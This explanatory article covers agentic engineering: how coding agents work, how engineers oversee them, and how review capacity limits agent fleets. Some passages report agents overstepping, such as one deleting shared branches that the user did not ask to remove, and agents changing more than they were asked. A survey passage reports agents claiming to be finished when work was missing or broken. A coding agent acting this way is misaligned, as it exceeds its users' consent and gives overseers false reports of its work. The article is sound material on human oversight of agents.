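# Agentic engineering: overseeing, checking and answering for the work of coding agent fleets

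## What vibe coding, agentic engineering and agent fleets are

Agentic engineering is professional software development in which AI agents write most of the code, while people direct the agents, check the result and answer for it. These coding agents plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and tests, and return a finished change. An engineer may work with one agent or with an agent fleet, several coding agents working at the same time under one person or team. Vibe coding uses the same tools, but a vibe coder describes what they want and accepts the model's code without examining it.

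Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 and adopted "agentic engineering" a year later. A company that calls its work agentic engineering is promising quality, but people who use the term disagree about what an engineer must do to deliver it.

### One change, from request to release

Karpathy's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) describes MenuGen, a small web app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. Suppose a team runs an app like this and somebody asks for a new feature that adds credits to a customer's account when the customer buys them.

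The request becomes a ticket in the team's list of work. The code is in a repository, which stores the project's files and a record of every past change. An engineer who picks up the ticket works on a branch, a line of changes separate from the shared main version. A diff compares the old files with the new ones line by line. When the work looks finished, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues check before it joins the main version.

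Some of the checking is automated. An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. A test for this feature might simulate a purchase and confirm that the balance rises by the right amount. A continuous integration service runs all the project's tests whenever someone submits or updates a pull request. Meanwhile, a colleague reads the diff, comments on it, and approves it or sends it back. Once the tests pass and the colleague approves, someone merges the pull request, adding the change to the main codebase. A later release delivers it to customers.

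A coding agent can take over the middle of this sequence, from the ticket to the pull request. The stages on either side remain.

### How an agent carries out the task

In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison gives a short definition of agents: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An agent is built around a large language model, which can only produce text. A program sends the model the engineer's request and a list of available tools, such as searching the files, editing a file or running a command. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs that tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

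For the credits feature, the model's first reply might request a search for the code that handles payments, and its next few might open the files found. The agent then edits the code, adds a test and runs the whole test suite. Two tests fail, and their error messages go back into the conversation. The agent makes further edits, and after dozens of tool calls the tests pass and it opens a pull request. Willison regards running the code as the agent's defining ability, because a model's output is of limited value unless the agent can run it and work towards software that demonstrably runs.

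The loop corrects only the errors that show up as failures. Karpathy recalled that in his real app, the agent tried to assign purchased credits by matching the email address on the Stripe payment to the one on the Google account. Customers can easily use a different address for each, and those who did would never have received their credits. A test that used one address for both would have passed.

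Engineers call the instructions, tools, permissions and automatic checks that surround an agent its harness, though Willison, in *How coding agents work*, uses the word for the agent software itself, because it wraps a language model. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, argues that the harness often matters as much as the model, which helps to explain why Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can seem much more capable than the same models in a chat window. A language model does not learn from its past mistakes, as Willison notes, but a team can write the lessons into the agent's instructions. After the email bug, for example, the team could add a line instructing the agent in every later session to tie payments to a permanent user ID.

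The engineer doesn't have to watch the loop run, so they can start a second agent on a second ticket. If both agents worked in the same folder, they would overwrite each other's edits, and a half-finished change by one would break the tests that the other was running. Git, the version control system that most teams use, addresses this with worktrees. A worktree is an extra folder with its own copy of the project's files on its own branch, linked to the project's shared history. Each agent gets a worktree and produces its own pull request.

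Worktrees separate the agents' files but little else. Two agents that share a test database can still interfere with each other. Two changes that each pass their tests can also break the software once both are merged, for example when one renames a function that the other has started using.

### What Karpathy meant by the two terms

Karpathy named vibe coding in a post that Martin Fowler (2026) reprints in full in *Vibe Coding*. He described it as programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud, accepted every change and no longer read the diffs. He pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and if that didn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension. He thought the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

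Many people now use "vibe coding" more broadly than it was defined, for any code that an AI system writes. Fowler and Willison both resist this. Willison wants a separate word for unreviewed, prototype-quality code because without one, people can't distinguish it from code that somebody has brought up to a production standard.

Karpathy made his own distinction between vibe coding and agentic engineering in a post of 4 February 2026, reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026). He wrote that when he coined "vibe coding", models were so limited that people mostly used it for demos and fun projects. A year later, programming through agents was becoming a default for professionals, "except with more oversight and scrutiny". The goal was to gain the leverage of agents "without any compromise on the quality of the software". Many people had tried to name this approach, and his current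 favourite was "agentic engineering", a term he did not claim to have invented. He chose "agentic" because, he wrote, engineers now spend 99% of their time orchestrating and overseeing agents instead of writing code themselves, and "engineering" because the work takes expertise that a person can learn and improve.

Karpathy returned to the contrast on 20 April 2026 at *AI Ascent 2026*, a gathering of founders and researchers hosted by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He said that vibe coding raises the floor by letting anyone make software, while agentic engineering is about "preserving the quality bar" that professional software already had. Agentic engineers can work faster, but they may not introduce security holes, and they remain as responsible for their software as before.

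The phrase "raises the ceiling", applied to agentic engineering, comes from Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which he had a language model write from his talk and earlier posts, and which he read before publishing. In the talk itself, he said that the ceiling on skill in this work is very high and that the best people gain far more than a tenfold speed-up, but he offered this as an impression and gave no measurements. The floor concerns who can make software at all and the ceiling concerns how much a skilled person can get done, so the two terms don't quite describe the same scale. The skilled person's work must also meet the quality bar.

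Other names have been proposed for the professional practice. *Vibe engineering* (Willison, 2025) suggested that label in October 2025, partly as a joke, for experienced people who use AI to work faster and stay accountable for what they produce. In February 2026, Willison added a note that "agentic engineering" seemed to be winning. *Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) adopts Karpathy's term, although Addy Osmani had previously favoured "AI-assisted engineering". He objected to Willison's label because a chief technology officer would worry on hearing that someone was "vibe engineering" the payment system. Fowler still prefers "agentic programming".

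### Three engineers and one pull request

The definitions classify easy cases the same way but differ on a harder one. Suppose three engineers each receive the same pull request for the credits feature, with the email bug in it. Ruth reads every line of the diff. Ivan reads the specification and the test results but not the code. Carl starts the app, buys some credits, sees his balance go up and merges.

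Carl is vibe coding by any definition. If the app is for his own use, few people would object. If it has customers, Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, would call this "grossly irresponsible", because his bugs harm other people. Ruth is doing agentic engineering if she understands what she reads, and she has a fair chance of noticing the email lookup.

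Ivan is harder to classify. Fowler defines vibe coding as not looking at the code at all, which would put Ivan beside Carl. Osmani would also exclude him from agentic engineering, which he says requires an engineer to review each diff as rigorously as a teammate's and keep out any module they can't explain. Under the definition Karpathy gave on stage, Ivan's classification depends on what his documents contain. If the specification requires a permanent user ID and a test buys credits with an address different from the login address, Ivan has stronger evidence about this particular bug than Ruth gets from reading the code, but if the agent based the tests on the same mistaken assumption as the code, he has almost no evidence about it.

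Unlike Carl, Ivan has accepted a duty to establish that the software is good enough, and a colleague can ask him how he met it. That difference would remain even if Carl's code turned out to be flawless. Willison (2025) was already emphasizing this duty a month after Karpathy's first post, when he wrote that developers have to take accountability for the code they produce. A definition based on that duty sets a standard but leaves the method open. Karpathy's own material doesn't settle the method either. The machine-written summary lists inspecting diffs among the agentic engineer's tasks, along with designing specifications, writing tests, managing permissions and isolating worktrees, but his spoken definition names only the quality bar and the responsibility.

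Real professionals have moved towards Ivan's position. Willison admitted in May 2026 that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production software, and that he feels guilty about it. He compares this to using an image-resizing service built by another team, where he would read the documentation, try the service and look at its code only if something went wrong. He says the comparison is imperfect because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect and cannot take accountability for its work. He also worries that each time an agent succeeds without review, he becomes more likely to trust one at the wrong moment.

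### From one session to a fleet

For much of 2025, coding agents needed frequent correction, so engineers stayed close to a single session. By October, Willison was hearing from experienced engineers who ran several agents at once on different problems. He was sceptical, but tried it and found it "surprisingly effective, if mentally exhausting". Then the models improved. Karpathy dates the change to December 2025, when he realised he could not remember the last time he had corrected an agent's output. Engineers could now delegate whole tasks, such as building a feature or reorganising a subsystem, and start others while the agent worked for a long time without help.

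In parallel sessions, the engineer still writes the instructions for every agent and collects every result. An orchestrator agent takes over that work by dividing a job among other agents and combining what they return. Given a request for a complete payment system, it might start one agent on the database, another on the purchase page and a third on the tests, each in its own worktree. Anthropic offers a feature that lets one agent lead a team of others in this way. The engineer then deals mainly with the lead agent. This saves the engineer's attention, which is likely to limit the size of a fleet well before the software does. But if the lead agent misreads the request, the mistake can spread to every agent it directs.

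Most users still worked with a single agent in spring 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a poll of 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April. Of those who described their set-up, 69% used a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones. Among those with specialised agents, 85% worked with them daily, as did 77% of those with coordinated agents, compared with 54% of those with one agent. Across the poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

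Other measures of adoption count different things. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looks for traces of coding agents, such as a co-author line, in public projects on GitHub, the largest host for shared code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) looks for similar traces in the newest public pull requests. Askayo's *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) relays the results of a survey that asked web developers how much of their code AI generates.

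| What the figure counts | Source and sample | Earlier figure | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI agents at work | Stack Overflow, 1,100 respondents, April 2026 | 31% (2025) | 59% |
| People who use them daily | Stack Overflow, same poll | 14% (2025) | 37% |
| GitHub projects that use coding agents | *Agentic Much?*, 128,018 projects, 21 February 2026 | 15.85–22.60% (earlier version, 129,134 projects) | 22.20–28.66% |
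| New public pull requests with an agent's mark | Amplifying, 1,990 pull requests, late November 2026 | none | 17.8% |
| Share of their code that web developers attribute to AI | Askayo, 7,258 respondents, 2026 | 28% (2025) | 56% |

The surveys probably overstate adoption. The web developer survey's organisers, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, warn that a questionnaire about AI attracts developers who already use it. Stack Overflow asked about work of any kind, not only programming, and compared a small poll with a much larger annual survey. The annual survey's respondents are also volunteers, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

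Counts from public repositories err in the other direction, because they miss some of the agents' work. Some teams squash all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which removes the agent's mark, and an agent on an engineer's own machine may record its work under the engineer's name. The counts also exclude private company code, where much professional work happens. None of the five figures separates agentic engineering from vibe coding. A mark on a pull request shows that an agent took part, but not whether anybody checked the work.

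### Whether this is management under a new name

Some critics think "agentic engineering" is a new name for old work. In *Karpathy said vibe coding is obsolete*, Jeff Gothelf describes each of the agentic engineer's listed duties as a part of product management, the job of deciding what a team should build and why. Writing specifications becomes defining the problem, supervising plans becomes setting priorities, and preserving quality becomes deciding what is good enough to ship. He argues that engineers have inherited this job because agents now write the code.

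Brunelle reaches a similar view from the engineering side in *Agentic Engineering Is Just Everything We Haven't Been Doing*. Clear tickets, current documentation, meaningful tests and designs that colleagues discuss in advance are all normal practices that teams used to drop under time pressure. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, wrote, "This isn't a new discipline, it's a new technique." Even Willison listed "a very weird form of management" among the skills that help when working with agents.

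*Is coordinating a fleet of AI agents the same as managing a team of people?*, by a writer who has led engineering teams for about 15 years, argues that it is not. Managing people is hard, he says, mostly because of what happens over years: careers, motivation, trust, and the moral weight of power over somebody's livelihood. None of that applies to a fleet of agents. He thinks the remaining work looks like that of a principal engineer, a senior technical role whose holder sets scope and guardrails, reviews work and protects the design without being anyone's boss. He too calls the supposed new skills mostly a relabelling of what senior engineers already need.

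Gothelf's translation also loses some technical content. He translates "managing permissions" as agreeing on scope with stakeholders, but a coding agent's permissions determine which commands it can run and which files it can change. Dealing with the MenuGen bug also required knowing why an email address is a poor identifier. The engineers who objected to Gothelf's argument similarly said that the work requires understanding the codebase.

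The critics' case is stronger on the skills than on the conditions in which engineers now use them. A colleague of Brunelle's observed that adding a principle to the documentation used to have little effect unless the whole team memorised it, whereas now every engineer's agent will read and follow it. Brunelle is more cautious, because a written rule is less flexible than practised judgement and agents lack the judgement to make up for that. Responsibility also changes. A manager can ask an employee who does careless work to explain it and can hold that person to account, but when an agent does careless work, the engineer who directed it has to explain it.

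## What overseeing a coding agent consists of

Oversight is whatever a person does before, during and after an agent's work to direct, limit, check and correct it, including reading the finished code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight. They acknowledge that their questions shaped these categories.

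### Four forms of oversight

In the study, a priori control means limits set before the agent has a task. One engineering manager kept a deny list of things the agent must never do, and added anything he didn't want it to delete. Another developer kept a file of standing instructions in the repository and considered it the most important asset in the setup. Others used the default settings without looking further. Instructions influence an agent but don't guarantee what it does. One participant said the agent sometimes followed them and sometimes went off on a tangent.

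In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together once there is a task, and the developer corrects it before the agent writes any code. If an agent working on the credits feature proposes to find the buyer's account by email address, the engineer can change one sentence of the plan instead of repairing code later. When an agent kept misunderstanding what he wanted, one participant wrote the few crucial lines of code himself and gave them to the agent. Participants also split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. They found it hard to judge how much detail a plan needed, because an agent fills the gaps in a vague plan with guesses. One had seen an agent make a technical decision in one part of a project, then a different one in another part hours later.

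Usage data also suggest that people have most of their influence through planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and attributed to users about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. However, users don't make all their planning decisions at the start. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in two other tools, in which developers rarely specified a task at the outset and instead refined their requests as they went. The developers in the Microsoft study may plan more than most.

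Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's commands and stated reasoning while it works, and stopping it if it goes wrong. One participant would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, because redirecting it midway rarely worked. But participants seldom monitored at all, and most never chose to read the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were small enough that participants lost little by waiting for the result. For production software, participants usually delegated jobs that an agent could finish in a few dozen seconds to a minute. One developer also found the reasoning unreliable, estimating that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but always sounded confident. Participants who did notice trouble often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

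Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work after a run. One, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo whose design didn't matter. Review was laborious because participants understood the agent's code less well than their own. They also had to start again after every correction, since a fix in one place might have changed something in another.

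### Four shortcuts in review

Participants coped with this work by using rules of thumb. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex for anyone to follow in full, but they do not settle which rules are safe.

Several participants treated the agent's plan as a record of its work. One read the plan and looked at the end result, but did not care what happened in between. Checking the plan and the result is a sensible way to judge the overall approach, and may be enough for a small task whose result is easy to inspect. But the agent writes the plan before it does the work, so the plan can't show whether the agent later departed from it. Suppose an engineer approves a plan that ties purchases to permanent user IDs. The agent then discovers that some older accounts have no such ID and uses their email addresses instead. Some customers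 still lose their credits, and the engineer can't tell this from the plan.

Such departures are common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 51% said they stepped in when an agent changed more than they had asked for, and 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

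Participants treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They could read test results much faster than code, but several pointed out that the proof depends on the quality of the tests. One was willing to ignore the source code entirely, provided that people reviewed the tests, took full responsibility for them and made sure they captured what the product manager or designer wanted. The shortcut is reasonable under those conditions, but it fails when an agent bases the code and the tests on the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that customers use the same email address for payment and login. If every test customer does so, the tests won't catch the error.

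Skimming works best for things that are missing or out of place. Before submitting code, one participant glanced at every method signature, the line that names a piece of code and lists its inputs, and asked the agent whether the odd ones were needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Skimming may be enough for a prototype, and on production code it can show a reviewer where to read closely. But a reviewer who only skims will miss an error that looks normal. For example, if an agent mistakenly looks up customers by email, the lookup is one ordinary line of code, and a summary saying it "matched each payment to the customer's account" would raise no suspicion. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

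When the work was unfamiliar, participants tended to defer to the agent because they had little to check it against. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Deferring makes sense when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice, or when a colleague who knows the language can check the result. Another participant gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both agents might make the same wrong assumption, such as that an email address identifies a customer.

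A developer who defers to the agent is also less able to recover when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, 4% of sessions that ran into trouble under apparent novices still ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of those under experts. A model made these ratings from transcripts, and "novice" refers to a person's grasp of the particular task, so a senior engineer writing Go for the first time could count as one.

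### Permission prompts, deny lists and sandboxes

An agent can also do harm that never appears in a diff. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Reviewing code afterwards can't prevent this, so the harness has to stop the command before it runs.

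A permission prompt pauses the agent and shows the person the action it is about to take, so that they can allow or refuse it. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, the default was to ask before every file write and every shell command. Teams can reduce the number of prompts with a deny list, which blocks certain commands or files outright, and an allow list, which lets certain commands run without a prompt.

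Rules that match the wording of a command are easy to make too broad or too narrow. An engineer who allows every Python command has allowed almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. Blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop a script from deleting the same files.

A sandbox limits what a command can affect, however the command is worded. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes in *Agent Sandboxing* a sandbox it built using a macOS security feature. Commands in the sandbox can read files on the computer, but they can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they can't use the network. OpenAI gives Codex similar defaults on a developer's own machine. Under these restrictions, an agent could edit the credits feature and run its tests against a simulated payment service, but it couldn't charge a real card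 or reach a production database over the network. It would have to ask for permission to do more.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Anthropic points out that every new capability needs configuring and that a task requiring the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't make the code correct, since an agent could write the email bug without leaving the sandbox.

### Why approving every action stops working

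In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Not all of these need permission, but a developer who has to approve every command and edit will soon face dozens of requests, most of them harmless.

Users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Even careful people would approve most requests, because most commands are routine. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they are more willing to object when they have something substantial to judge.

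Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests as they accumulate. But more than four in five dangerous commands got through even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than engineers at work. Anthropic also had an alternative to promote, an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

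In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

People who closely review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. The habit was more common among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). That gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more casually. These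 habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to intervening when something needs correcting. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which would give them more occasions to interrupt.

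Interruptions are a poor substitute for permission checks, because people mostly use them to correct the agent's direction. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. A destructive command can finish in a second, so someone who checks the screen every few minutes will usually see it too late.

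Agent makers have responded by making their agents ask people for approval less often. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic go further and use a second model to judge risky requests in the user's place. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions with this feature stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

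In tests Anthropic reported in March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the pull request's history.

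The case for this approach is that somebody who receives two requests a day can read both properly, but it depends on those being the requests that need a person's judgment. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guidance recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewing model to approve them. Anthropic still advises people to check actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

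### Longer runs

The Microsoft interviews took place before the improvement in models that Karpathy dates to December 2025. The participants gave their agents small tasks, and most worked at well-resourced technology companies where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered. The five who worked outside Microsoft described similar experiences, but Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research on longer, more complex tasks and on developers with fewer resources.

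Small tasks were still typical in early 2026, and the median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. The change was in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

But monitoring may have become more common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. That could reflect longer tasks, a different group of developers, or a broader idea of watching than the interviewers had in mind.

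*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026 to find out what supervising agents demands of developers and how they manage it. Some developers described agents that ran for days without interruption, which they attributed to detailed plans. Developers in these threads specified which files an agent could change, what it had to leave alone and how it should behave when finished. One had set up automatic monitors to detect stuck agents. Another described long sessions in which the agent built on its own earlier assumptions and drifted from the original scope. Nobody verified what the developers reported, and the researchers selected the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so these accounts can't show how often such runs succeed.

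Park and colleagues also watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. When the developers drew diagrams of how they supervised agents, some included waiting as a stage separate from monitoring. One participant alternated between the two, reading the agent's output for a while, doing something else, and stopping the agent if anything looked seriously wrong when he came back. While waiting, another sometimes watched YouTube, and a third planned the next task and gave instructions for it.

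## How many agents one engineer can supervise

A developer waiting for one agent can start another. The number of agents one person can keep usefully at work is called the fan-out, a term from research on people who control several robots at once. Robotics researchers derived a simple formula for it in the early 2000s. The formula also applies to coding agents, but it overestimates the number unless it accounts for waiting, interruptions and tiredness.

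### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot crossing a field of rocks and trees. It travels in the direction its operator sets until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits for instructions. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its progress falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it moving again. The fan-out is the length of the whole cycle divided by the part that needs the operator:

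fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, in which the engineer reads the result, asks for corrections and sets the next task. While the first agent runs, the engineer can give two others 10 minutes each and return to the first just as it stops. The fan-out is 20/10 + 1 = 3. It would rise to 5 if each agent could run for 40 minutes or if the engineer needed only 5 minutes for each.

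Short tasks leave an engineer little time to supervise a second agent. If an agent runs for 45 seconds, the median in Anthropic's data, and the engineer takes another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out is 2. If reading and replying takes five minutes, the fan-out is 1.15.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator could ignore a robot for longer if the robot moved more slowly. They also describe a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but its operator could spend so long writing the orders that nothing was gained. Engineers face the same trade-off when they write a detailed specification, because the writing counts as interaction time.

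The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but in practice it grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to choose which robot to help next and work out what has happened to it. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining this context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

### Agents that wait unnoticed

The simple formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it stops. In reality, the operator may be busy with another one or may not have noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the time each vehicle costs:

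fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the earlier example waits 10 minutes for the engineer, the fan-out falls from 3 to 20/(10 + 10) + 1 = 2. Cummings and Mitchell offer this way of calculating fan-out as a more realistic upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person can handle.

Researchers measured how long drones waited for an operator's attention in an experiment with 12 people, mostly military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones followed planned routes, which the operators had to change when something unexpected happened. In the busier sessions, counting the waiting time lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. For example,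 some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling.

Estimated capacity fell by 36% even in the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The operators who struggled most had software that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

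Only three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying their numbers elsewhere. Waiting is also less dangerous in software development, because a coding agent with an unanswered question just stops, while a neglected drone can fly into enemy fire. An agent that has misunderstood its task and keeps working is a greater risk than one that is waiting.

### Review as a queue

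Even an engineer who notices every finished change can't review them all at once. Suppose the engineer can review two changes an hour on average, and each agent submits one every two hours. Four agents would then submit two an hour, exactly as many as the engineer can review. A queue would still form, because agents finish at irregular times and some changes take much longer to review than others.

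The simplest random model of a queue, known as M/M/1, has a single reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and review times that are mostly short but occasionally long. The average time from submission to finished review depends on the gap between the two rates:

average time = 1 / (reviews per hour − submissions per hour)

If three agents together submit 1.5 changes an hour and the engineer can review 2, a change takes an average of 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2 hours to get through review, including half an hour of review and an hour and a half of waiting. Four agents submit 2 changes an hour, which equals the engineer's capacity. The backlog then grows without limit, because the engineer loses time whenever the queue happens to be empty and has no spare capacity to make up for it.

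An engineer can cap the backlog by making each agent wait until its last change is reviewed before starting another task. Four agents can then have at most four changes outstanding. Software engineers call this method backpressure, in which a fast producer has to slow to the pace of whoever receives its output. The table compares the two arrangements, using standard queueing formulas and assuming that each agent works for two hours on average before it submits.

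| Agents | Time to finished review if agents keep submitting | Time to finished review if agents wait | Changes reviewed per hour if agents wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 36 minutes | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2 hours | 44 minutes | 1.10 |
| 4 | grows without limit | 54 minutes | 1.38 |
| 8 | grows without limit | 2 hours 8 minutes | 1.94 |
| 20 | grows without limit | 8 hours | 2.00 |

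Backpressure keeps the delay finite, but it doesn't make the engineer review faster. Going from four agents to eight adds about one reviewed change every two hours. Going from eight to twenty adds almost nothing, and each of the twenty agents spends about 80% of its time waiting for its review to finish. An idle agent costs little, but the main codebase keeps changing while the agent's work waits to be merged, which makes conflicts more likely.

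The engineer can't finish more than two changes an hour, however large the fleet, which is five times what a single agent would deliver. The fan-out formula gives the same limit, since 120/30 + 1 = 5. Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, also gives this limit. It says that the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits how much faster the whole job can go. Review takes up a fifth of each cycle, so the work can go at most five times faster. Osmani (2026) applies the law to coding agents in *The Orchestration Tax is You* and identifies the engineer's judgement as the part that can't run in parallel.

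The model is optimistic in assuming that each change needs only one review. If one review in four ends with a request for another round, three agents that together submit 1.5 new changes an hour create two reviews an hour, and the backlog grows without limit. In practice, engineers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully. Osmani warns that an engineer's standards will quietly slip in this way when a system has more agents than the engineer can keep up with. The same can happen across a whole company when colleagues share the reviewing.

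### Five practices for running several agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied how developers cope with these demands. In June 2026 they interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once, half of them doctoral students on research internships. Eight of the 14 reported running three sessions at a time, the most common arrangement. Each participant's maximum at once was between three and eight, except for one who had delegated small, isolated issues across 20 sessions in the cloud.

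Most of the 14 participants had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting. On average, participants estimated that parallel sessions accounted for 45% of their coding and single sessions for 49%. Supervising the agents then filled the waiting time. One participant who ran five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort, and Long and colleagues grouped their ways of managing it into five practices.

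The first is planning, or deciding what can usefully run at the same time. Participants broke large goals into smaller tasks and often chose one to watch closely while the others ran in the background. Before starting an agent, they gathered the files, constraints and success criteria it would need. Nine had turned such instructions into reusable files or other reusable material.

Isolating the work keeps agents from interfering with one another. Eleven participants divided tasks so that no two agents would change the same code, and some also used separate branches or worktrees. One who had let agents overlap in the same repository spent more time reconciling their changes than doing the tasks one after another would have taken. Another accepted the overlap and resolved the conflicts later. Peter Steinberger, a programmer quoted by Willison (2026), similarly runs between three and eight agents,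 mostly in one folder, because he finds this the fastest way to get things done.

Logging makes up for the limits of the developer's memory. Seven participants kept text files of decisions and results, which they could read when they returned to a session and give to the next agent. One participant described concentrating on one window and then being unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Willison once lost track of a feature he had built in a temporary folder. He lost the code when his computer crashed, but Claude Code rebuilt it from the session logs.

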